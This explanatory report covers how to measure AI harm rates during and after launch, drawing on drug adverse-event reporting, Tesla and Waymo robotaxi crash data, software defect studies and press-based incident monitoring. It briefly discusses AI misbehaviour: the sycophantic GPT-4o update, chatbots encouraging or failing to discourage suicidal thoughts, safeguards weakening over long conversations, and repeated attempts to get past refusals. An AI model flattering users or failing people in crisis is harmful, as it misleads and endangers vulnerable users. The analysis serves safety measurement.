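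Researchers tend to choose drugs for such studies because something notable happened with those drugs, so the examples can't show how common the effect is. Hoffman and colleagues studied 100 drugs with FDA alerts. They compared the number of reports in the six months before and after each alert, and over twelve months where possible. As a control, they repeated the calculation for a "sham alert", an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. They had enough earlier data to do this for 43 drugs, and for 61 pairs of a drug and a reaction named in an alert.

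| | Median change after real alert | Median change after sham alert |
|---|---|---|
| All reports on the drug, 6 months | +1% | +9% |
| All reports on the drug, 12 months | +5% | +30% |
| Reports of the named reaction, 6 months | −3% | 0% |
| Reports of the named reaction, 12 months | −4.8% | +59.3% |

Reports did not generally surge after real alerts. They rose by at least half within six months for 7 of the 43 drugs, the same number as after the sham alerts. Reports of the named reaction did rise sharply for some drugs. Hoffman and colleagues found that most of these reactions involved the heart or blood vessels, but they also included suicidal behaviour and hostility.

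The last row of the table, the only one with a statistically significant difference, shows a flaw in the control. The four quarters after a sham alert are the four quarters just before the real one. The FDA often issues an alert because reports of a reaction have been increasing, so reports are most likely to rise in those quarters. The change after a sham alert is therefore too high a baseline for judging the change after a real one.

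The comparison could miss a surge for two other reasons. It seems to leave out the quarter in which the alert appeared, so it would miss a burst of reports that lasted a few weeks. An alert can also lead doctors to prescribe less of the drug. If prescriptions fall by a fifth and reports per prescription rise by a quarter, the number of reports stays the same. The study is good evidence that long-lasting surges are not the norm, but weak evidence that publicity has no effect. It also came from AdverseEvents, which had the same commercial interest as before.

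### GLP-1 drugs and suicidal thoughts

People take GLP-1 drugs, such as semaglutide, for diabetes and weight loss. In July 2023, the European Medicines Agency was reviewing these drugs after Iceland's regulator passed on reports of suicidal thoughts and self-injury. News media around the world covered the review.

The FDA had received similar reports. In January 2024, it announced that its preliminary evaluation had found no evidence that the drugs cause suicidal thoughts or actions. It said that the reports often contained limited information and that other factors could explain the events. Its review of clinical trials also found no link, but the FDA said it could not definitively rule out a small risk because few such events occurred in either the treatment or comparison groups. In January 2026, it asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the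 labels of GLP-1 drugs for weight loss.

Better evidence thus did not support the suspicion that the reports had raised. The number of reports that resulted from the publicity is harder to determine. Coverage probably prompted some patients and doctors to report events they would otherwise have blamed on something else. But use of the drugs was also growing quickly, and some people in any large group will have suicidal thoughts whatever medicine they take. To measure the publicity's effect, researchers would have to compare reports per user before and after July 2023 and check whether reports of unrelated reactions rose by as much.

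The original reports were still useful because they led regulators to examine trial data that could answer the question, which is the purpose of spontaneous reporting.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Reports of harm from AI also need to be divided by use, and AI companies can do this more easily than drug regulators because they have usage logs. If complaints stay level while sessions double, either the system has become safer or people have become less willing to complain.

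The findings on severity probably apply to AI too. Early users of a new chatbot may complain about odd or mildly offensive answers that nobody would bother to report a year later, while a death or a large fraud is likely to be reported whenever it happens. A company should therefore track serious and minor reports separately. It should not assume that serious reporting stays constant over time, given the findings on the four blood-pressure drugs.

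Reports that staff ask for need a separate label, because their number depends on whether staff keep asking. Suppose account managers telephone every business customer during the first two months, as the Japanese representatives visited hospitals. Reports will fall when the calls stop, and the company could mistake this for an improvement. A change in reporting rules can also raise the number of reports without any increase in harm. Reports on drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in Germany rose between 2017 and 2018, probably because companies had to start forwarding non-serious cases to the European database, according to *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*.

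The timing does not apply to AI. Weber's peak came after about two years, by which time an AI company may have replaced its model several times. Hoffman and colleagues found growth lasting three quarters, but even that may be longer than the whole launch period of a free chatbot. The antidepressants whose reports peaked again after new approvals may be a better guide. A chatbot that gains the ability to control a computer attracts new uses and attention, so reports could surge again even if the product is years old.

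Losartan tablets also contain the same drug in their fourth year on the market as in their first, so if reports per prescription fall, the cause must be the patients, the doctors or the reporting. An AI system may have changed over the same period, which is one more explanation to rule out.

Medicines and AI also differ in who reports harm. A doctor who treats dozens of patients with the same drug can notice that several have developed the same problem, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. A chatbot user sees only their own conversations and may not realise that something went wrong. Much of the public record of AI incidents depends on journalists, who need a story to be new. This could make an early surge stronger for AI than for medicines, but nobody appears to have published the data needed to test it, which would be the number of reports per session from an AI launch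 onwards.

Evidence from medicines provides almost no guidance on AI misuse. Dubrall and colleagues excluded cases of intentional misuse from their German data. Patients and doctors also generally want a drug's harms to be known, whereas a scammer who uses a chatbot to write messages wants to hide it, and the victims may never learn that AI was involved.

However, AI companies can test for stimulated reporting in a way that was not possible with the GLP-1 reports. After a news story about a harm, a company can run the same classifier at the same threshold on random samples of conversations from before and after the story. If complaints triple while the share of harmful conversations stays at 4 per million, the story has probably changed what people report. If both triple, the harm has probably become more common, perhaps because people got the idea from the story.

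## Extra staff, usage limits and quick fixes at launch

A company usually has more people watching a system at launch than it will keep on later. These extra staff find more of the harm that occurs, which raises the count of recorded harm, just as company visits to Japanese hospitals raised it for new medicines. They also prevent some harm by stopping a dangerous session or fixing a fault the same day, which lowers the count. Both effects end when the extra staff leave, but because they work in opposite directions, the count may hardly change.

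Suppose a system gets into 100 dangerous situations per million sessions, both at launch and afterwards.

| Per million sessions | At launch | After the extra staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 100 | 100 |
| Share that staff prevent from causing harm | 60% | 20% |
| Harmful events | 40 | 80 |
| Recording probability | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 20 |

Harm has doubled, but a manager who looked only at the records would conclude that the extra staff had made no difference. The recorded count stays the same whenever the probability of recording harm falls by the same factor as the harm rate rises. When the staff leave, the count drops if they mostly found harm, which makes the system seem to improve, and rises if they mostly prevented it, which correctly shows that harm has increased.

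A company can partly separate the two effects by logging every time staff step in. In this example, it would have logged 60 interventions per million sessions at launch. But cautious staff also step in when nothing would have gone wrong, so real logs tend to overstate how much harm staff prevented.

### Tesla's robotaxis in Austin

Tesla began carrying passengers in self-driving taxis in Austin, Texas, on 22 June 2025, with extra staff and limits on use. Tesla hand-picked online influencers to be among the first riders, who paid a flat $4.20, and the cars covered a small part of the city with a "safety monitor" in the front passenger seat, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025). The service closed from midnight to 6 a.m. and could stop in bad weather, Outlook Business reported. Tesla used about a dozen cars, according to Bloomberg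 Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

Tesla relaxed these conditions over more than a year. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to a blog post critical of the company (Motorhead, 2026, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*). Staff at first followed in a chase car, and later only took occasional remote control (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Tesla reports that rides without monitors started in Dallas and Houston in April (Tesla, 2026) and in three Florida cities in July (Tesla, 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*).

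The vehicle also changed on 3 September 2026, when Tesla put its first Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. These cars first had an 11 p.m. curfew, but Tesla later ran them round the clock, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

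Some launch conditions remained after the monitors were gone. In July 2026, Tesla was still keeping its cars to less busy neighbourhoods outside the centres of cities such as Miami and Houston, according to *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Tesla's finance chief said the company wanted to solve its problems in a small, controlled fleet before expanding. That is sensible, but it leaves the company with little evidence about how its cars perform in busy city centres.

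### Crashes per mile before and after the monitors left

Early reports put the crash rate too low. In autumn 2025, ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* counted four crashes in 250,000 miles in Austin, or one every 62,500 miles. The OECD's *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes in Austin Despite Safety Monitors* (2025) also listed at least four as of late October. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* has a fuller list, with seven crashes by the end of September, or one every 36,000 miles over the same mileage.

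By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes. Fortune (2026) compared this with an estimated 800,000 miles driven by mid-January, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. Nearly all of those miles were driven with a monitor in the car.

Tesla later said its cars had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor by 22 July 2026 and 1 million by 3 September. Motorhead puts the total through September at nearly 2 million miles and counts 24 crashes in those cars. The table's mileage figures for each period are estimates that assume growth of 10% a week between Tesla's two dates. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that mileage was growing slightly faster than that, according to a transcript from AllMind AI.

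| Period | Monitor in car | Miles | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | Yes | 800,000 or fewer | 14 | 17.5 or more |
| Late January to July 2026 | No | about 480,000 | 9 | 19 |
| August 2026 | No | about 460,000 | 9 | 20 |
| September 2026 | No | about 1 million | 6 | 6 |

Crashes per mile did not clearly rise when the monitors left. With monitors, there were 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, which, allowing for chance, is compatible with a true rate of about 10 to 29 per million miles. Over the whole period without them, there were 24 crashes in 2 million miles, or about 12 per million, which is compatible with a true rate of about 8 to 18. These ranges overlap, so the data can't establish that the rate fell either.

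The early rate may also be too low, because the estimate of 800,000 miles could include miles driven in the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla's cars have a safety driver. Austin's cars had covered only 250,000 miles by the autumn, so reaching 700,000 there by the end of November would have required very fast growth.

Robotaxis without a monitor crashed about as often per mile in August as in the months before, and much less often in September. Motorhead's headline says the robotaxis became less safe, but it relies on monthly crash counts, which tripled from three to nine in August and were still at six in September, while mileage was growing quickly. September's rate may be too low because it is the latest month and some crashes may not have been reported yet. When ArenaEV made its count a year earlier, only one of that September's four crashes had become public. Motorhead wrote in late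 November, which left more time for reports to arrive.

The monitors may still have prevented some crashes. Tesla was updating its software and adding quieter areas during the same months, so the cars might have crashed even less with monitors aboard. Tesla doesn't appear to have published how often monitors stopped a car.

Musk described the first rides without monitors as "randomly selected", according to a transcript from Stock Alarm. If Tesla did assign monitors at random, comparing rides with and without them would have been the best available test of the monitors' effect. At a baseline rate of 17.5 crashes per million miles, however, each group of rides would have had to cover about 1.4 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The whole fleet had driven less than that when Tesla began removing the monitors.

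### "Zero notable incidents"

In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that the cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Government documents had listed at least 17 incidents by May, which Dow cites as an objection, but a monitor was present in all 17, so none of them occurred in the unsupervised miles. Motorhead's count of three crashes without a monitor in each of May and June is better evidence against the claim, though whether any of those six was notable depends on what Tesla meant by the word.

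Even driving 380,000 miles without a crash would have been weak evidence of safety. Fortune cites an NHTSA estimate that the average American has a crash every 500,000 miles. A fleet with that crash rate would have a 47% chance of driving 380,000 miles without a crash, and a fleet that crashed twice as often would have a 22% chance.

### What the crash reports left out

For nearly a year, Tesla marked every description of its crashes as confidential business information, so outsiders could count the crashes but not tell what had happened in them. According to Electrek, Tesla was the only operator of automated cars to do this. It released all 17 descriptions in 2026.

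Without the descriptions, a reader could have blamed Tesla's software for all 17 crashes or for none. Somebody ran into or brushed against a stopped Tesla in six of them, and the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a fence, a pole or a parked truck, in eight.

Extra staff can cause harm as well as find and prevent it. Staff caused two of the eight collisions with stationary objects. In July 2025, a car stopped and would not go on, so the monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control and drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator drove a car into a construction barricade. Motorhead counts five such crashes through September 2026, three of them after the monitors began to leave.

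Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. These reports can't be used to measure how dangerous takeovers are, because they leave out takeovers that ended without a crash. Estimating the risk would require the total number of takeovers, since five crashes would be alarming out of ten takeovers but not out of fifty thousand.

The monitors could also be hurt in crashes. In another crash in July 2025, an SUV hit a slowly moving robotaxi from behind, and the monitor later reported pain and sought medical evaluation. If the front seat had been empty, the crash might have caused no injuries. Removing monitors can therefore lower the number of recorded injuries even if the cars drive no better.

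Crash reports for automated cars depend less on staff attention than complaints about a chatbot do. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that these cars tend to have advanced recording equipment, so companies can generally report their crashes quickly and in detail. Extra staff probably have little effect on whether a serious collision is found, but they could have more effect for a scraped bumper.

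NHTSA's reporting rules don't require companies to give their mileage or fleet size. Since 16 June 2025, six days before Tesla's launch, companies also no longer have to report some minor crashes. Comparing Tesla's first months with those of an older robotaxi service would therefore make Tesla look somewhat better than it should.

### Waymo's published mileage

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, volunteers its driverless mileage. In the study described in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it was the only operator whose crash rate the researchers could calculate. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is an American research body funded by car insurers.)

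The researchers had the mileage but still had to filter the crash reports that several companies had filed from 2021 to 2024. They deleted hundreds of duplicates and removed cases where the automation was off or no real crash had occurred, which left 736 crashes on public roads. They then kept only the 22% that they judged an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or one every 780,000 miles. This rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, where the public service began in 2020, and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo began limited operation in 2024, its rate was 4% higher than the human rate. A newly opened city might be more dangerous, but the Austin sample was small, so the difference could easily be chance.

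The same filtering weakens Fortune's comparison, in which Tesla's cars crashed up to eight times as often as human drivers. IIHS estimates that around half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, while companies report even very minor crashes involving their cars. If only 22% of Tesla's 24 crashes without a monitor were serious enough to report to the police, about five would remain, or one every 380,000 miles. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because the 2025 rules already exclude some trivial crashes.

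Scale matters as much as openness. Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October 2026, but Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla announced in December that it had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but it was unclear whether this included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). A total that combines supervised and unsupervised miles can't be used to measure what happened when the monitors left.

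### Why the first sites mislead

Companies tend to launch in places where they expect things to go well. Economists call the resulting error site selection bias. The best-known measurement of it is in Hunt Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), which studied a programme that mailed American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'.

Allcott analysed 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme, covering 8.6 million households. The results from the first 10 sites substantially overstated the savings at the next 101, even after he adjusted for differences using detailed household data. Utilities in more environmentalist areas had joined first, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy, so the effect shrank when they expanded the programme to others.

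Each of the ten early trials could have been sound for its own site. The error was treating those sites as typical, and running ten trials instead of one did not remove it. Tesla's crash rates in quiet neighbourhoods have the same problem, and data from such neighbourhoods in five cities is not much better evidence of crash rates elsewhere than data from one.

Epic, which sells hospital record systems, used data from three health systems to develop a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. In a 2021 study, Wong and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, where it scored 0.63. They defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain some of the gap.

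That study did not examine help from the seller's staff, which could make pilots even more misleading. If a vendor's engineers spend the first three months retraining nurses and following up on unanswered alerts, the pilot measures the combined effect of the software and the engineers. The next forty hospitals may get only the software and a support phone number. They would probably miss more alerts, and nobody there would be assigned to count the missed ones.

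### Staged releases and usage limits for language models

AI companies often release a new model to a small share of users first. Choosing that share at random avoids the selection problem, because the early users resemble the rest. But each stage has to last long enough for problems to surface. OpenAI finished releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update to all users on the second day, but didn't recognise the problem until about the fourth.

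Usage limits reduce exposure, and they can also lower the harm rate per attempt or per user. Someone trying to get past a model's refusals may need many attempts. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a user who spends every message on an attempt has a 22% chance of succeeding in a day with a limit of 50 messages, and a 92% chance with a limit of 500. A company that raised its limit tenfold after a launch with few incidents would be allowing hundreds of attempts per user per day, which the launch had hardly tested.

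Usage limits also cut conversations short. If a model's safeguards tend to weaken after a hundred exchanges, a launch that limits conversations to 40 will produce no evidence of the problem, however many people take part.

A launch response team affects how long each fault lasts. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the system prompt one Sunday night and started restoring the old version of the model the next day. Suppose a fault harms 10 people a day. It would harm 10 people if the launch team fixed it within a day, and 140 if a smaller team later took two weeks. Each fault would then do fourteen times as much harm after launch, even if the model were no more prone to faults.

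### Records for each version

A fix is a good reason to expect less harm, but it also makes the earlier data less relevant, so the company has to choose between a larger sample and a more relevant one. In an invented example, a model causes 20 recorded harms in its first million sessions, and 5 in the next million after the company patches it. Pooling the two periods gives a rate of 12.5 per million, which describes neither version. The patched version's rate of 5 per million is the better forecast, but 5 events are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6 to 11.7.

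Pooling is reasonable if the patch could not plausibly affect the harm in question. A fix to how a chatbot displays tables shouldn't change how it responds to people in distress, but a change to its training or refusals might, and could also create new faults.

Incident reports should identify the exact version of a product, because one name can cover several. Within about five days in April 2025, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT meant the updated model, then the same model with new instructions, then the restored older one. A report from that week that gave only the name could refer to any of them. Reports should also list the filters, the tools the model could use, the usage limits and whether extra staff were on duty, because any of these can change the harm rate even when the model stays the same.

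The name "Cybercab" also causes confusion because it covers both driverless and supervised cars. Loynds reports eight Cybercab crashes by November 2026, but only four involved the fully autonomous cars that carry passengers in Austin. The other four involved cars with steering wheels and human supervisors, in Austin, Utah, Pennsylvania and Florida. A single crash rate for all eight would mix supervised driving with the service the public uses.

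Outsiders may be unable to correct such mistakes. NHTSA lets companies request confidentiality for the driving system's version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the description of the crash. When a company withholds the version, people outside the company and the regulator can't tell whether a later drop in crashes followed a software update, a move to easier streets or a change in staffing.

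## Counting use and allowing for late reports

To turn a count of harms during launch into a rate, a company has to choose a unit of exposure and measure it. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn that crash counts for self-driving cars are not estimates of risk until someone defines the corresponding exposure.

Event counts can mislead even when they are reported with mileage. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage and their "disengagements", the times when the automation gave up control or a human took over. Companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so a low disengagement rate could reflect a good system or easy roads. Lin and colleagues add that severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles, far more than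 a newly launched fleet drives.

### Units of use for AI systems

The mile is an obvious unit of exposure for cars, but AI use can be measured in several units, and the choice of unit can reverse a trend. In an invented example, a chatbot that also runs agents has 40 harmful events in its launch month and 60 in a month half a year later. Agents cause 10 of the events in the launch month and 30 in the later month. Sessions with people in a mental-health crisis account for 20 and 24, respectively.

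| Unit | Launch month | Six months later | Change in harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 events, 1 million users | 60 events, 2 million users | −25% |
| Sessions | 40 events, 10 million sessions | 60 events, 12 million sessions | +25% |
| Tokens | 40 events, 10 billion tokens | 60 events, 60 billion tokens | −75% |
| Agent hours | 10 events, 20,000 hours | 30 events, 100,000 hours | −40% |
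| Sessions by people in crisis | 20 events, 10,000 sessions | 24 events, 30,000 sessions | −60% |

Harm per session rose by a quarter, while every other rate fell. Agents caused less harm per hour and crisis conversations caused less per session, but both grew much faster than ordinary chat, which raised the average for all sessions.

Harm per user is the natural measure of how many people get hurt, but it counts someone who logs in once a month the same as someone who talks to the chatbot all day. Tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, are easy to count and reflect the length of a job. But a new model that reasons longer will use more tokens to answer the same question, so harm per token can fall even if the model is no safer. Agent hours suit harms such as deleted files, although a faster agent does more in an hour and so has more chances to go wrong.

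Counting sessions by vulnerable people comes closest to measuring the opportunity for harm, at least for harms that mainly affect them. But the company has to infer who is vulnerable, usually with a classifier. If an update makes the classifier flag milder conversations, the number of flagged sessions grows and the rate of harm per flagged session falls. A company that picks its unit after seeing the results can often find one that shows progress, so it should choose before the launch.

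Combining several units into an index doesn't remove the problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI usage with an index of incidents and finds that usage is rising substantially faster. The finding held up under extensive sensitivity tests, but the incident index mixes actual harms, misuse that companies stopped, and allegations in lawsuits. The usage index mostly reflects consumer products, although the paper is mainly about businesses and agents. The gap could also arise if the share of incidents that get recorded has fallen.

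### Software defects and new installations

Software engineers have studied the link between use and recorded faults for longer. *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems* (Hackbarth, Mockus and colleagues, 2014) describes how Avaya, a supplier of business phone systems, measured the quality of its releases. In records of 272,000 installations and upgrades of one product, the number of serious defects found by customers rose linearly with the number of installed systems. A release could therefore have many recorded defects simply because many customers had installed it.

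Avaya instead measured the share of systems that had a serious defect within one, three or six months of installation, counting only systems that customers installed in roughly the first seven months after a release. If customers install 1,000 systems in that period and 15 have such a defect within three months, the score is 1.5%, which meets Avaya's standard of 2%.

This measure gives every system the same number of months in which to fail. A simple count would make recent installations look safer because they had had less time to go wrong. But the measure is slow, as the three-month score isn't final until ten months after release. It also describes early customers, as Avaya intended. Later installations go more smoothly because the company has fixed early defects, so the score is fair for comparing releases but overstates the risk to later customers.

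The choice of measure can also change which release looks best. Mockus and Weiss (2008) compared six releases of a telecommunications system on defect density (defects relative to the amount of code) and on the quality customers experienced after installation. Releases that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. Six releases are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that the two measures aren't interchangeable.

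Dey and Mockus (2020), in *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric*, analysed crashes in Avaya's mobile apps. They identified the number of new users as the main factor and found no direct link between crashes and how long or how often people used the apps. If this held for an AI product, recorded faults would drop when sign-ups slowed, even if the product and its existing users' activity stayed the same.

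Dey and Mockus propose crashes per user as a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the amount of use. This works well for the Android app, where crashes grew almost in proportion to new users (with an exponent of 1.02 to 1.04). For the iOS app the exponent was 1.6, so doubling the number of new users roughly tripled the crashes and raised crashes per user by about half. A busy iOS release would therefore look worse than a quiet one even after dividing by users.

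They also looked at 4,430 popular JavaScript packages, measuring use by downloads and faults by reported issues. Crashes per user had fallen over time in the mobile apps, but issues per download rose for 45.8% of the packages. A company therefore has no standard curve for predicting how its own fault rate will change after launch.

### Press reports compared with mandatory crash reports

Outsiders who study AI incidents often have only press reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well such reports track harm from self-driving cars. They compared monthly incident counts in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies testing such cars in California must report to the state within ten days. They say the period covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.

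The correlation between the two series was 0.123, which means that a straight line based on one series explains only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the press series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, the highest for any shift up to six months. None of the correlations was statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once from the press data and once from the state's data. The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months. Given how often each phase occurred in each series, chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a classification achieves:

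kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.062 is very poor.

The test was somewhat unfavorable to the press data. In 46 of the 85 months, the database had no incidents, which put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The state's data never fell into that phase, so the two series could agree in at most 39 months. They agreed in 13 of those, compared with about 8 expected by chance. That agreement is still weak, but not as weak as it looks from the kappa.

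Small numbers also weaken the correlation. The database had between zero and four incidents a month. Suppose California averaged 10 collisions a month, with a standard deviation of 5, and journalists reported one in 15. Even if they chose at random, the expected correlation would be only about 0.4. The database also includes incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which the state's records of autonomous testing don't cover.

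Cruise provides stronger evidence that press counts can show the wrong trend. The robotaxi company suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the press data, incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the following six months because the suspension itself attracted coverage. That rise was not statistically significant, but the press data did not show the fall in collisions.

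Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can get more out of the same press reports by reading them. Using only the articles, they identified Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points in exposure. Their argument is plausible, but they already knew the industry's history, so the test wasn't blind.

### Incidents per mile

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage records to calculate an incident rate for the 48 months from December 2020 to November 2024. They found 39 press-reported incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The rate fell by an estimated 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. If that decline is real, the rate roughly halved over the period, from about 2.2 per million miles to 1.1.

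However, the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had been constant, chance alone would produce a trend at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless suggest that growth in deployment, not rising risk, drove the number of incidents. The data are compatible with that explanation, but also with a constant or modestly rising rate.

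The mileage may also be a poor match for the incidents, because it covers only California and some incidents happened elsewhere. Lin and colleagues note that California has had different reporting requirements for testing and commercial service, so the mileage could leave out some commercial driving. If the missing share grew as companies moved from testing to paid rides, the trend in the calculated incident rate would look worse than the true trend.

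### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfake use

Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues instead counted the stars on eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users give a project a star to bookmark it or show approval. The researchers halved each star's weight every 24 months and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention.

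An analysis of 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 found a break in March 2022. For 43 months afterwards, the adjusted measure of risk stayed above its historical average by 0.43 standard deviations.

Stars are a weak measure of exposure. A star shows that a programmer liked a tool, not that anyone used it, and one user may make a single joke video or thousands of scams. Stars on open-source tools also don't account for deepfakes that people make with commercial apps. Dey and Mockus regard downloads as a far better measure of use, but downloads don't show what people do with the software.

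Another problem is that the researchers scaled the index from 10 to 100, so measured exposure could grow at most tenfold. Incidents rose about 32-fold, from an average of 0.2 a month before July 2020 to 6.5 a month after the break. Incidents per unit of measured exposure therefore had to rise at least threefold, whatever happened to actual use. If the number of deepfakes grew a hundredfold, incidents per deepfake actually fell.

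The researchers repeated the analysis with stars losing half their weight in 6, 12 and 24 months. They found a shift to higher risk each time, although its date moved by up to several months. These checks test whether the result depends on how quickly interest in a tool is assumed to fade, but not whether stars measure use.

The most recent results depend heavily on the index. From February to September 2025, incidents reached 13.2 a month, the highest level in the study, but the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really fallen or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

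### Separate trends for harm and use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a framework for working with such imperfect data. It begins with a precise question that specifies the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. For example, an analyst might ask how many self-driving cars (subject), per million miles driven on US public roads (opportunity), have incidents involving injury or property damage (risk event) in a calendar year (timeframe).

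The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure separately for two periods, using the best available evidence. The best is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then a plausible range from experts. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should abstain.

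The framework assigns one of four labels, depending on how exposure and harm per unit of exposure have changed.

| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the question is "unclassifiable". The labels describe changes, not the amount of harm, so "mitigating" can apply while total harm is growing.

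Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 self-driving car incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, using federal crash reports. They estimated that mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 incidents per million miles to 5.4. The 2025 mileage depends partly on Waymo's share of the industry's total, for which they used the average of two figures, 49% and 68%. Using only one of those figures would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, still below the 2024 rate. But since June 2025, companies have not had to report some minor crashes, which would exaggerate the improvement.

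Misuse is much harder to classify. Mengesha and colleagues abstained from classifying deepfake investment scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, because nobody knows how many of either are attempted. They considered using the number of Americans online to measure exposure to scams, but that number has hardly changed since 2023, so dividing by it would give the same trend as counting victims.

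### The chatbot self-harm case

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked how many times a year the chatbots encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

Incident databases were of little use for this. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the researchers, using a language model, estimated that the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Nearly all of those cases came from two entries about broad patterns, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

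The researchers therefore built an estimate from partial sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all chatbots, which they estimated had 34 million weekly users in the US in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

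They based the share of bad responses on OpenAI's tests of its own models, assuming 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October after an update. Under these assumptions, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while exposure tripled, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. The result was "mitigating", with a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

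The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Under those assumptions, there is about an 82% chance that harm per conversation clearly fell and a 14% chance that it clearly rose. Their method subtracts the smaller figure from the larger, counts only the difference, about 69%, towards the four labels, and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer.

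The estimated number of harmful conversations is probably too high because OpenAI ran its tests on especially challenging conversations, where models are more likely to fail. Other companies' chatbots may also behave differently. If these errors were similar in both years, the trend is more reliable than the estimate for either year.

Annual totals also don't show changes within 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, harmful conversations would have peaked at roughly 600,000 in July and fallen to about 130,000 in December. Total harm was therefore falling quickly by the end of the year, even though it rose by two-thirds overall. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses such reversals. The most relevant comparison for judging a launch is between GPT-5's first two months and the period after the October update. A forecast from the first two months would have overstated the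 later rate of bad responses by a factor of 2.5.

### Correcting for late reports

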